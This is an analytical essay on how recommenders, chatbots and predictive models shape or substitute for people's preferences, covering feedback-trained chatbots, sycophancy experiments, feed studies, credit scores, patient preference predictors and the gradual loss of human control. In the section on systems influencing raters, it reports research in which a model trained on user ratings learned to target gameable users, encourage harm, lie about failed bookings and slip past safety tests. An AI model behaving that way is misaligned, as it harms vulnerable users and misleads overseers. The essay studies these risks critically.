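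Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to detect, because checking them against outcomes reveals no error. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape outcomes and still make predictions that no practical test can distinguish from the truth. To find the bank's mistake, someone would have to offer the lowest rate to randomly chosen borrowers and see how many repay.

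### Which of a person's preferences should count

If a system changes what people want, they may judge the change differently before and after it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant has meanwhile eased her worries about her health because this made her more satisfied, then ordering the food satisfies a preference that the assistant helped create.

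Their formal model adds a changeable "cognitive state" to the usual description of an AI system acting in the world. This state includes a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function for scoring the system's actions. Because those actions can change the state, the system's designers have to decide which reward function counts at each moment.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy videos, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he is now scores each showing at −100, and Bob the conspiracy theorist would score it at +100. Suppose there are three days, and that both versions of Bob score a day without videos at 0:

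| Whose preferences count | Score for three days of videos | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's on each day | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Shows them |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | Shows them |
| Bob's at the start | −300 | Doesn't |
| Those Bob would have had without the system | −300 | Doesn't |
| Bob's on each day, but the system may not alter them | Not allowed | Doesn't |
| Bob's today, ignoring all later days | −100 on the first day | Doesn't |
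| Those that someone has picked as correct | −300 or 300 | Depends on the choice |
| Every version of Bob, none of whom may lose out | −300 and 300 | Doesn't |

Most people would probably side with Bob's initial preferences. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, a system that follows those preferences will keep showing him the videos, and will try to win him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves Derek's initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

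The scores alone don't determine which preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can look desirable in a different story with the same scores. Suppose Bob grew up believing a conspiracy theory, and the videos are good history documentaries that he would dislike at first and later be glad to have seen. The rules that protected him in the first story now keep him from learning anything. The last rule in the table, which Carroll and colleagues propose, allows influence only when every version of the person considers it at least as good as having no system. In both stories, this rule requires the system to do nothing.

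Designers of existing systems have in effect already chosen among these rules. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time resemble the first rule in the table, since they count each click as the user makes it. RLHF resembles the second, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them. Making a system ignore the future prevents some influence, such as converting Bob, which brings a benefit only from the third day, but it doesn't prevent clickbait, which works immediately and reduces users' trust in the platform later.

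Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that developers stop treating preferences as a fixed target and govern how systems change them. They say that, among other things, people should endorse the changes on reflection and the changes shouldn't result from manipulation. They note that schools and public health campaigns shape preferences on purpose, and that many people accept this. But Bob the conspiracy theorist may also endorse his change on reflection, so later endorsement alone can't be enough.

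I think the most defensible rule for adults is to require both earlier consent and later endorsement. The person first accepts a kind of influence, knowing that it may change her, and afterward still approves when she learns how it worked. People who take up therapy or music lessons often meet both conditions. The rule has the drawback of letting Bob refuse the documentaries, but other people have to accept such refusals too.

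### Systems that learn to influence the people who rate them

The theory shows that a system can have an incentive to change people, but not that a real system would learn how. Some of the evidence comes from simulations. According to *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans found that recommenders readily promote polarising political content early on so that users accept more recommendations later. Simulated users respond as programmed, so this shows what a system would learn if people were that easy to influence.

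Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small, safety-trained Llama model and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users, whom the researchers call gameable, gave the chatbot better ratings if it encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encourage them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

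In another setting, simulated users were unsure whether to do something risky, such as try smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and the users became much more likely to go ahead. This is the clearest case of a system changing what simulated users choose, but also the least realistic, because the researchers programmed these users to enjoy the harmful choice and then rate the model more highly.

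The obvious remedies worked poorly. When safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, the model was nearly as harmful as without them but did better on safety tests. In a setting where the chatbot had learned to lie that failed bookings had succeeded, using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and they showed no difference from the original model when 2% of users were gameable.

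The study involved no real people, so it can't show how many users are gameable or how much a chatbot could change them. But it shows that an average over all users can hide serious harm to a few. Companies train on this kind of feedback, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update it later withdrew.

### What flattering chatbots do to their users

Experiments with people show that a chatbot can change how someone sees a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how much 11 AI models flatter. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which people asked whether they were in the wrong and the community said yes. On average, the models told posters they were not at fault in 51% of these cases.

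The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read either a flattering answer or one that agreed with the community. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that was set up to be either sycophantic or not. Afterwards, everyone rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

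| Effect of the flattering version | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +2.04 points | +1.04 points |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 points | −0.49 points |

People also rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in a later version of the study, published in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

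The smaller effects, from the real conflicts, are more relevant. But both experiments compared a flattering chatbot with one that didn't flatter, and the second may have caused some of the difference by making people more self-critical. Nobody checked whether participants later apologised. Some may also have been right about their conflicts, in which case a chatbot that agreed with them did no harm.

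People often don't notice this kind of influence. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and others in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a writing assistant that favoured one side. The participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's view, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% when it didn't.

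It is less clear how long such effects last or how deep they go. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) finds that interacting with language models temporarily shifts people's value priorities towards personal concerns, but it cites another study, *Brief Chatbot Interactions Produce Lasting Changes in Human Moral Values*, that reports lasting effects.

### Switching feeds on Facebook and X

The largest field experiments concern social media feeds. In the best-known one, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months during the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms, and the political content they saw changed substantially, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler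 and colleagues, 2026) also cites studies of Google's search engine and YouTube that found little evidence of filter bubbles.

Gauthier and colleagues thought that switching an algorithm off might not undo what it had already done. In the summer of 2023, they paid active American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, which they assigned at random. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had used the chronological feed before and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately. The figures are in percentage points:

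| Outcome | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were. The group that switched off was three times as large, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain the difference. Switching in either direction had no detectable effect on party allegiance, hostility towards the other party or well-being. The shifts in opinion came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

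The accounts people followed may explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect. The algorithm promoted posts by political activists, and people who switched it on began to follow more of the conservative ones. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Someone who has used the algorithm for years and turns it off still follows the accounts it led her to. If the same is true of Facebook, the null result there shows that a chronological feed doesn't reverse earlier effects within three months, but it doesn't show whether there were any.

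That explanation is plausible but not established. The 24% of people who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently to algorithms. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but the researchers couldn't adjust for personality. The platforms also differ, and one could explain away almost any null result by saying the damage had already happened. Randomly assigning new users to one feed or the other would be a better test.

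The X experiment shows that a feed can change opinions, but not that it makes its own predictions come true. It does show part of a feedback loop. The earlier feed helped create these people's interest in conservative activists, and a model trained on whom they follow will treat that interest as their preference.

### Inauthentic value shifts

Even if systems do change what people value, it isn't obvious that anyone has been wronged. Buijsman and colleagues argue that such changes can damage autonomy, the ability to live by values that are one's own. Their argument has three steps:

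1. A change in someone's values is authentic only if she could become aware of it. Otherwise she can't judge whether it fits her practical identity, meaning the central commitments that guide how she sees the world and acts.
2. AI systems can change people's values without their noticing, and these changes can add up over many interactions.
3. Such systems can therefore leave people with values that aren't authentically theirs, even if nobody intended it.

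They think the danger is greatest for people outside WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies, because language models tend to express American values.

The philosopher Aboodi published a critical commentary in 2025, and Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez replied in *Inauthentic Value Shifts* (2026). According to their summary, he argues that inauthentic shifts may be a problem when they result from manipulation but aren't a separate problem, and that the concern with authenticity and autonomy is peculiar to WEIRD cultures.

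The first objection has some force. People who move to a new city or make new friends often pick up values without noticing, and few would call those values inauthentic. The first step of the argument depends on what "could become aware" means. Nearly every change passes if it is enough that a friend might point it out, but most of what people learn from their surroundings fails if the person must notice the change herself. The evidence for the second step is also weaker than it looks, because Jakesch's experiment measured opinions about social media, not anyone's central commitments.

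But if only manipulation is objectionable, which feeds are objectionable depends on what counts as manipulation. Graff (2025) argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that standard accounts require a manipulative intention or attitude, and that often nobody behind a social media feed has one. On those accounts, Aboodi would have to accept a feed that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist as a side effect of maximising clicks. He could avoid this by adopting a broader account, which Buijsman and colleagues also mention, that counts carelessness about how one influences people as manipulation. A company that had seen evidence of such effects and ignored it would then be manipulating its users. That would cover most of the cases that worry Buijsman and colleagues, and the two sides would disagree mainly about harm that nobody could have foreseen.

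The cultural objection is weaker. People can have their own reasons to object if a chatbot gradually makes their children's values more American, even in societies where individual authenticity may well matter less. They might care about duties to ancestors, or about a way of life that survives only if most people share it. Even without a theory of autonomy, a religious community can mind losing its young people to values that none of its members chose or discussed.

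## Profiles and predictions that speak for a person

A model can also take a person's place without changing her, when others consult a profile or a prediction instead of asking her. Developers do this when they replace human raters with AI ones. The practice is easier to criticise when the person could have answered for herself than when she is unconscious and her doctors have to decide anyway.

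### Data doubles and the spread of credit scores

In *The surveillant assemblage* (2000), the sociologists Haggerty and Ericson described how separate systems for watching people were merging. These systems record what someone does as streams of data, such as her payments, journeys and phone calls, and combine them elsewhere into what Haggerty and Ericson called a "data double". Companies and officials can study the double and make decisions about her without meeting her. In *The artificially unintelligent data double*, Lageson (2025) considers these representations increasingly powerful but still fundamentally flawed.

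A credit score is a data double with the narrow purpose of estimating how likely someone is to repay a loan. In *The Off-Label Use of Consumer Credit Ratings*, Rona-Tas (2017) borrows a medical term to describe its use outside lending. American car insurers use credit scores to set premiums, landlords to choose tenants, and employers to hire. The US law that Pratt (2010) quoted in testimony to Congress allows credit bureaus to supply reports for employment and insurance as well as for loans. The National Consumer Law Center's *Mission Creep* (2022) also lists their use in gas and electricity deposits and in a Trump administration rule on immigration.

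A Canadian man learned only by contacting a credit reporting agency that his car insurer had requested his credit score and credit file, so he could hardly have objected earlier. When he complained to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the insurer maintained that it had collected only the score. It used credit scores to prevent and detect fraud when it assessed claims, so a number designed to predict loan repayments had become evidence about whether his claim was honest. The office had to consider whether a reasonable person would find this use appropriate.

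Such uses can make a small error grow. Suppose a bank wrongly records that a woman missed a payment. Her credit score falls, her insurer raises her premium by $40 a month, and an employer turns her down. Short of money, she then misses a payment, and her score falls again. Even if she gets the bank to correct its mistake, the payment she did miss stays on her record. Rona-Tas argues that such error propagation and performativity can lock some borrowers into downward spirals and others into upward ones.

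### What relatives know about a patient's wishes

Unlike the credit applicant, some people can't speak for themselves. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stopped. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

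In many countries, surrogates (the relatives or others who decide for a patient who cannot decide for herself) must follow a standard called substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into the factual question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if she had been able to, and the moral claim that people ought to follow that decision. A predictor can help only with the factual question.

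Surrogates often misjudge what treatment a patient would want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, draw on a review of 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and their surrogates guessed the answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin the law would appoint. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help either, although this is less certain. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review that found a median agreement of 71% between surrogates and patients, includes a small 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate.

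Shalowitz and colleagues then compared surrogates with a crude rule based on opinion polls. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and doesn't want it otherwise. The rule used no information about the patient, but it was right in 78.5% of cases, while surrogates who had known her for years were right in 78.4% of the same cases. Most of the scenarios were fairly easy, though, because they involved familiar situations such as comas.

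The rule and the relatives can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. In one poll that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of American adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule is right about all of these people and wrong about everyone who would want to be kept alive. Relatives may be less accurate than the rule for typical patients but more accurate for unusual ones.

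### The patient preference predictor

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version of this rule, the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, they wanted to survey large numbers of people about their age, religion, education, values, experiences and wishes in various medical situations. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which wishes, then estimate, for example, an 80% chance that an unconscious patient would refuse a ventilator. Rid and Wendler wanted doctors and relatives to use the estimate when deciding together.

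*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first working version, which used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information that hospitals are likely to have, and a third added details about personal preferences. All three did better than the participants' partners, and the best result was 70.6%.

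That figure is less impressive when compared with a simple guess. *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences* used the Swiss part of the same survey programme and found that 65.2% of respondents wanted resuscitation, so guessing "yes" for everyone would have been right that often. If the two samples are similar, the best predictor was only about five percentage points more accurate.

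Only 9.3% of respondents in that survey correctly assessed how likely a 70-year-old is to survive resuscitation outside a hospital, and people who overestimated the chances were more likely to want it. A model that predicted every answer perfectly would therefore reproduce their misunderstanding. A doctor can tell a conscious patient the real odds and ask again, but a predictor trained on uninformed answers can't replace that conversation.

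No hospital had adopted a predictor by October 2025, 18 years after the original idea, according to *Patient preference predictors revisited*.

### Right about the group and wrong about the person

The Swiss result shows why an accuracy figure needs a comparison. Figures about groups are even easier to misread. Suppose that 70 of 100 patients want resuscitation and 30 don't, and that three models try to predict who is who:

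| Model | Predicted to want it | Correct predictions | Correct about the 30 who refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks 70 patients at random | 70 | 58 | 9 |
| Predicts "yes" for everyone | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Knows something about each patient | 70 | 84 | 22 |

The random model correctly predicts that 70% of the group want resuscitation. But it is right about an individual only 58% of the time on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and it would have doctors resuscitate 21 of the 30 people who don't want it. A hospital could use this model to decide how many resuscitation teams to train, but a doctor couldn't rely on it to decide whether to resuscitate a particular patient, and she couldn't tell that from the group figure. The second model is right about 70% of patients but wrong about everyone who doesn't want resuscitation.

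### How well digital twins imitate individuals

Researchers now try to imitate individuals with digital twins, language models that use a person's past answers to predict how she would answer new questions. In the best-known project, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built AI agents from interviews with about 1,000 people. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that agents of this kind score 0.83 on a large survey of American attitudes, or 0.86 when survey answers are added to the interview. Agents that use only demographic data score 0.74. In economic games, where people make choices about money, the score is 0.66.

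These scores divide the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency, because people often give different answers when they retake a survey two weeks later. Another set of twins, based on a survey of 2,058 Americans, scores 0.88 with this adjustment and 0.72 without it. The adjustment is fair, since no model can be expected to predict random changes. But a family that hears "88% accurate" will probably think the twin gives the right answer 88% of the time.

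*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found much weaker results on new kinds of questions. Twins with detailed information about each person had an accuracy of 0.748, while those with only demographic data had 0.746, a difference that could easily be chance. Random answers scored 0.629. The measure gives credit for near misses, which makes high scores easier to get. If people's answers were spread evenly between 0 and 1, someone who guessed 0.5 every time would score 0.75.

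The correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers is more revealing. It averaged only about 0.2, which accounts for roughly 4% of the differences between people. The detailed information improved the correlation, so the twins reflected something about individuals, but not much. Their answers also varied less than people's did, which is a serious drawback for people with unusual wishes, who have the most to gain from a model of their own.

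The two sets of results may differ because the questions differ. An interview about someone's life probably touches on many of the attitudes that a general survey covers. It may reveal far less about how the person would act in a situation they have never discussed, and many patients have never discussed feeding tubes.

### A predictor trained on one patient

Earp and colleagues nevertheless propose to build a twin for each patient, which they call the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. They would further train a language model on the patient's emails, blog posts, medical records or questionnaire answers, ideally with her permission. If most women like S would refuse tube feeding but S's own writing suggested she would want it, the P4 could detect this. The original predictor, which relies on what similar people want, would probably miss it.

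In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) objects that such a model is never the right tool. If the patient's writing contains evidence of her wishes, people can read that evidence directly and in context. If it doesn't, the model will still produce a plausible answer, based at best on what other people want.

A hypothetical example in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the first half of the dilemma. A P4 points to an email from 1990 in which John told a friend that he would never want to live on unable to communicate, like the friend's father after a stroke. The family can judge that email for themselves, including whether John still thought so decades later. The email itself helps them, so a good search tool would do just as well.

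The dilemma is less convincing when the evidence consists of hundreds of small hints, none of which means much by itself. A model might combine them better than a tired relative could. But nobody could check its answer against any particular thing the patient wrote, and language models' answers sound confident whether or not the evidence supports them. The P4's designers acknowledge this risk and want its predictions to include a statement of how uncertain they are.

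Testing a P4 is also difficult, because an unconscious patient can't confirm a prediction. Earp and colleagues suggest comparing predictions with the answers of healthy people, and with those of patients who are about to lose the ability to decide. Even these answers may change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their wishes about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways.

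### The blue bus and the patient's own reasons

Even if engineers solved all these problems and the predictions became extremely accurate, some philosophers would still object. E. J. Jardas, David Wasserman and David Wendler answered six objections based on patients' autonomy. Mainz (2022) calls their defence convincing but adds an objection of his own in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*.

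Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compares the predictor to a puzzle from law. A blue bus hits Jane's car. The Blue Bus Company runs 99% of the blue buses in her city, and the Red Bus Company runs the rest. A somewhat reliable witness thinks the bus belonged to the Red Bus Company. If the witness is right 80% of the time, the odds are still about 25 to 1 that it belonged to the Blue Bus Company. Yet most American courts would not hold the Blue Bus Company liable on statistics alone, without evidence about this particular bus.

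In Sharadin's medical version, a patient has refused a certain kind of care in a written directive, but 99.94% of people like her want it. Her doctors conclude that she must have been wrong about her own wishes and give her the care. Nobody recommends this, but it is hard to fault on grounds of accuracy. Suppose that 1% of people accidentally write the opposite of what they want. Among 10,000 patients like her, about 100 refuse the care by mistake and only six refuse it sincerely. The doctors would then be right to think that about 94% of the refusals are errors.

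Sharadin suspects there is no real problem with using statistics in this way. If he brings his host wine because she listens to public radio, whose listeners tend to prefer wine to ale, he isn't assuming that the radio controls her taste. She may feel insulted only because his explanation sounds as though he is. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler likewise argue that the predictor treats a patient's background as evidence of her wishes, not their cause. They add that evidence in court has to overcome a presumption in favour of the defendant, whereas the predictor is meant for cases where neither treatment is the default. Relatives who know the patient is unusual can also overrule the predictor, unless the hospital has made the predictions binding.

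These are good replies when the patient left no instructions, but they don't explain why it would be wrong to override a directive. The best explanation is that a directive is a decision as well as evidence of what the patient wants. Sharadin thinks it odd to want doctors to follow a directive for its own sake, regardless of what one really wants. But people often care about having the final say over their own bodies, even though they know they make mistakes. If doctors suspected that a conscious patient's refusal was a mistake, they would ask her again, and they would have to accept the refusal if she confirmed it.

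Another objection concerns the patient's own reasons. Mainz describes an argument by the philosopher Stephen John that a religious man might want a predictor to use his religion but not his ethnicity. His religion is part of why he wants a treatment, while his ethnicity only correlates with wanting it. Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler reply that autonomy concerns how his life goes, which includes the treatment but not the surrogate's reasons for choosing it. If leaving out his ethnicity lowered the chance of a correct prediction from 75% to 55%, then on their view leaving it out would respect his wish but compromise his autonomy.

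This seems too narrow. If the man recovered and learned that his doctors had used his ethnicity after he explicitly asked them not to, he could reasonably feel wronged even if the treatment was right. But the objection would also rule out much of what relatives do. As Earp and colleagues point out, a husband who remembers what his wife wanted doesn't need to understand why she wanted it, so it would be a double standard to demand that understanding from a predictor.

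### Preferences about how others decide

Mainz's own objection is that patients also have preferences about who or what should predict their wishes. He imagines Adam, who hasn't spoken to his mother for years and strongly believes she should have no say in his care. Adam would want doctors to switch off his life support but has told nobody. His mother guesses this correctly, while the rest of the family guesses wrongly. If the doctors exclude her, as Adam would wish, they will keep him on life support against his wishes. If they instead use a predictor that agrees with her, they will switch it off as he wants, but perhaps they will have reached that decision by a method he would have hated.

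Mainz cites a survey in which roughly 15% of people didn't want anyone to use a predictor for them. He argues that if 15% of patients wanted to refuse life support, nobody would take that as a reason to withdraw it from everyone by default. He sees no principled reason to treat preferences about using a predictor differently. Doctors could use the predictor to guess who objects to predictors, but some patients might object to that too, and so on without end.

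In practice, a hospital can end the regress by asking patients on admission whether they would accept a predictor, much as it asks for their next of kin. This doesn't help with patients who arrive unconscious. For them, Mainz's objection applies equally to relatives' guesses, as he acknowledges, so it gives no reason to prefer relatives to a predictor. Many people want their family to decide mainly because they expect the family to know their wishes. Earp and colleagues report that only 21.8% still give priority to family involvement when they learn that relatives often don't know those wishes.

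In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 relatives who had made decisions for a patient. Five wouldn't use a predictor because they had decided according to what was best for the patient. The other 21 supported using one, but a common view was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made.

### An election with a perfect forecast

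The directive suggests that a correct prediction doesn't carry the same authority as a decision. This is easier to see in a case without medical uncertainty. Suppose a town with 1,000 voters has to decide whether to build a bridge, and a model correctly predicts how each of them would vote, with 520 for the bridge and 480 against. The council could cancel the election, save the cost of holding it, and build the bridge.

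The forecast might even represent the town better than an election would. If only 600 people voted, the bridge could lose by 310 to 290 because many of its supporters work late or are too ill to leave home. The forecast would include those supporters. Anyone who thinks an election is only a way to find out what people want should prefer the forecast.

But an election also gives voters the power to decide. A neighbour who takes a car without asking has done something wrong even if its owner would have agreed to lend it. A perfect prediction that a woman would sell her house for $300,000 doesn't transfer the house to the buyer. Until she signs, she is free to refuse, even if she never would. The 480 opponents of the bridge have a reason to accept an election they lost, because they took part on the same terms as everyone else. They don't have that reason if the council relies on a forecast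 and builds the bridge without asking them.

The forecast also depends on a campaign that might no longer take place. People read and argue about the bridge partly because they will have to vote. If the council no longer held elections, many would stop, and the model would have to predict what they would have thought after debates that never happened. Voters would have no result to compare with its predictions, so whoever ran the model could announce any figures they liked.

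Voters could still delegate small decisions to the model, provided that, say, 50 of them could demand an election at any time. Without such a right, the model would displace them even if it never made a mistake.

### People who cannot speak for themselves

S can't vote, sign a document or take back a decision, so a predictor wouldn't stop her from doing any of these things. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty (making one's own decisions) from autonomy as authenticity (having decisions fit one's preferences). Neither a predictor nor her husband's guess adds to S's sovereignty, but a predictor that is more accurate than her husband can do more to make her treatment fit her preferences.

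This is the best case for prediction, and it is strongest for patients with no family or friends to consult. Without a predictor, strangers decide for them with almost no idea of their wishes. Even a predictor modestly better than chance would help some of them avoid months of treatment they would have hated. For other patients, a predictor could also relieve relatives who feel solely responsible for a death.

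It matters who builds the predictor, though. Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, points out that designers have to choose which facts about a patient to include and how to weight them. Different reasonable choices may lead to different predictions. If a patient has no relatives, there is nobody to notice that another model's prediction would have led doctors to keep her alive. Some of the surrogates interviewed also worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions might be biased against minority groups.

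The ability to decide is also often a matter of degree. Someone with dementia may not understand a choice between two operations but may still pull out a feeding tube every time a nurse inserts it. Earp and colleagues agree that doctors should ask about such a patient's present attitudes as far as she can express them. But busy hospital staff who have a quick and apparently accurate prediction might stop trying to find out what those attitudes are.

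For people who can still speak, the most promising use of a predictor is to help them write their own instructions. Earp and colleagues credit Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style with suggesting that a P4 could draft a directive for the person to correct and approve while she is well. Her corrections would show where the model was wrong about her, and the finished document would be her decision. This wouldn't help everyone. Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* notes that young people who have accidents may never have expressed any wishes about treatment. Some may not have had any, and a predictor would then give their families an answer to a question the patient had never considered.

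## Whether people lose control when measures are optimised

If a woman lets a model draft her medical instructions, then corrects and signs the draft, she has kept control of her treatment. It is less clear what people lose when nobody asks them to correct anything, since a person can lose control in one sense and keep it in others.

### Autonomy, domination and steering

- Autonomy is the ability to form one's own aims. A person lacks it if something else settles what she wants and she can't examine or revise the result.
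- Freedom from domination means that nobody has unchecked power over her. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could start tomorrow.
- Steering is the practical ability to redirect outcomes. A person has it if, when she wants something different, she can bring it about at a reasonable cost.

They come apart in cases like these:

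| Case | Autonomy | Freedom from domination | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A runner happily adopts her weekly mileage as her goal | Disputed | Kept | Kept |
| A smoker gives a friend $500 to keep if she smokes in the next three months | Kept | Kept | Reduced for three months |
| A system always gives a town's residents what they would have chosen | Kept | Lost | Depends on the operator |

The runner can stop counting whenever she chooses, and Nguyen is undecided about whether value capture of this kind harms autonomy. But if her goal is a fitness score from an app, and the company changes the formula to favour the classes it sells, she will want to take those classes. Whoever sets a measure she has adopted has power over her aims, so a person whose values are captured can also come to be dominated.

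The smoker deliberately gives up some control, since a cigarette in week six will cost her $500. But she chose the goal herself, and the terms also bind her friend. The arrangement would be worse if her friend could decide what counts as smoking or extend the three months.

The town is the hardest case. Like the council with a perfect election forecast, the system gives residents what they want without asking them, and its operator could change it without asking them either. The philosopher John Tasioulas, in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, objects to an ethics of AI that only maximises the fulfilment of preferences, partly because the procedures people use matter as well as the outcomes. The operator's power to change the system may do no harm if it is never used and the system is known to be perfect for ever, but residents of a real town would need a way to find out that the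 system had stopped serving them and a way to replace it.

### The argument that people lose the ability to steer

The argument for a loss of control concerns steering:

1. Organisations increasingly make decisions by optimising measures of what people want.
2. These measures miss things that people value, and the scores don't show what is missing.
3. People normally correct such mistakes by choosing something else, complaining, leaving or voting.
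4. Organisations increasingly read these signals through measures too, or use systems that shape them.
5. Therefore, people become less able to redirect outcomes.

In a hypothetical case, a widower looks forward to a few minutes' talk with the driver who delivers his groceries. The supermarket optimises delivery times and customer ratings, and its new schedule leaves the driver no time to talk. The widower gives two stars. Most low ratings follow late deliveries, so the company's model infers that the driver was slow and tightens the schedule. The complaints form only lets him choose between "late", "damaged" and "missing". He moves to another supermarket, but it uses the same software. Voting would not help either, because no party has a policy on whether delivery drivers have time to talk to customers.

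The conclusion also assumes that people lose old ways of correcting measures faster than they gain new ones. The argument's premises alone don't establish this, and it may be false. For example, if the supermarket let customers write whatever they liked and had a language model read every comment, it could learn about the conversations, which a manager with 100,000 comments to read would probably miss.

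### Getting what we can measure

The best-known source of the argument is *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He expects machine learning to make people much better at getting "what we can measure", which could lead to a "slow-rolling catastrophe". One of his examples is law enforcement that lowers the number of complaints and raises people's reported sense of safety. At first it does this by making people safer, but eventually it does so by hiding its failures and suppressing the complaints that were supposed to correct it. People respond with better measures and new restrictions, which help until the system is too complicated for anyone to see what needs fixing.

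In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. This figure allows for the chance that alignment succeeds. If alignment failed as badly as possible, he would expect a loss closer to 100%. The guess covers all failures of alignment, so it doesn't show how much of the danger comes from bad measures.

Critics have attacked the story from opposite sides. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* asks why the story is likely enough to worry about. On its reading, easy-to-measure goals are always easier to optimise than hard-to-measure ones, but the argument works only if the gap is much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. If AI improved equally at pursuing both kinds of goal, there would be no particular reason to expect the measurable goals to crowd out the rest.

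The gap looks smaller now than it did in 2019. Language models can usually make a letter kinder when asked, although nobody has a good measure of kindness. But developers still train and test these models largely with scores, and OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows that a model's scores can improve while it becomes worse for its users. The gap probably varies by task. It is narrow for letters, which the writer can read before sending, and wide for advice that takes ten years to prove wrong.

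The opposite criticism is that the catastrophe wouldn't stay slow. In a comment on *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020), Donald Hobson argues that most goals that are easy to measure end in disaster if something optimises them hard enough. An AI system told to reduce crime might start by improving education and reducing lead pollution, but he sees no sharp line between such steps and using nanotechnology to rewire people's brains. If he is right, it matters less whether complaint forms work, because people would lose control before they had much to complain about.

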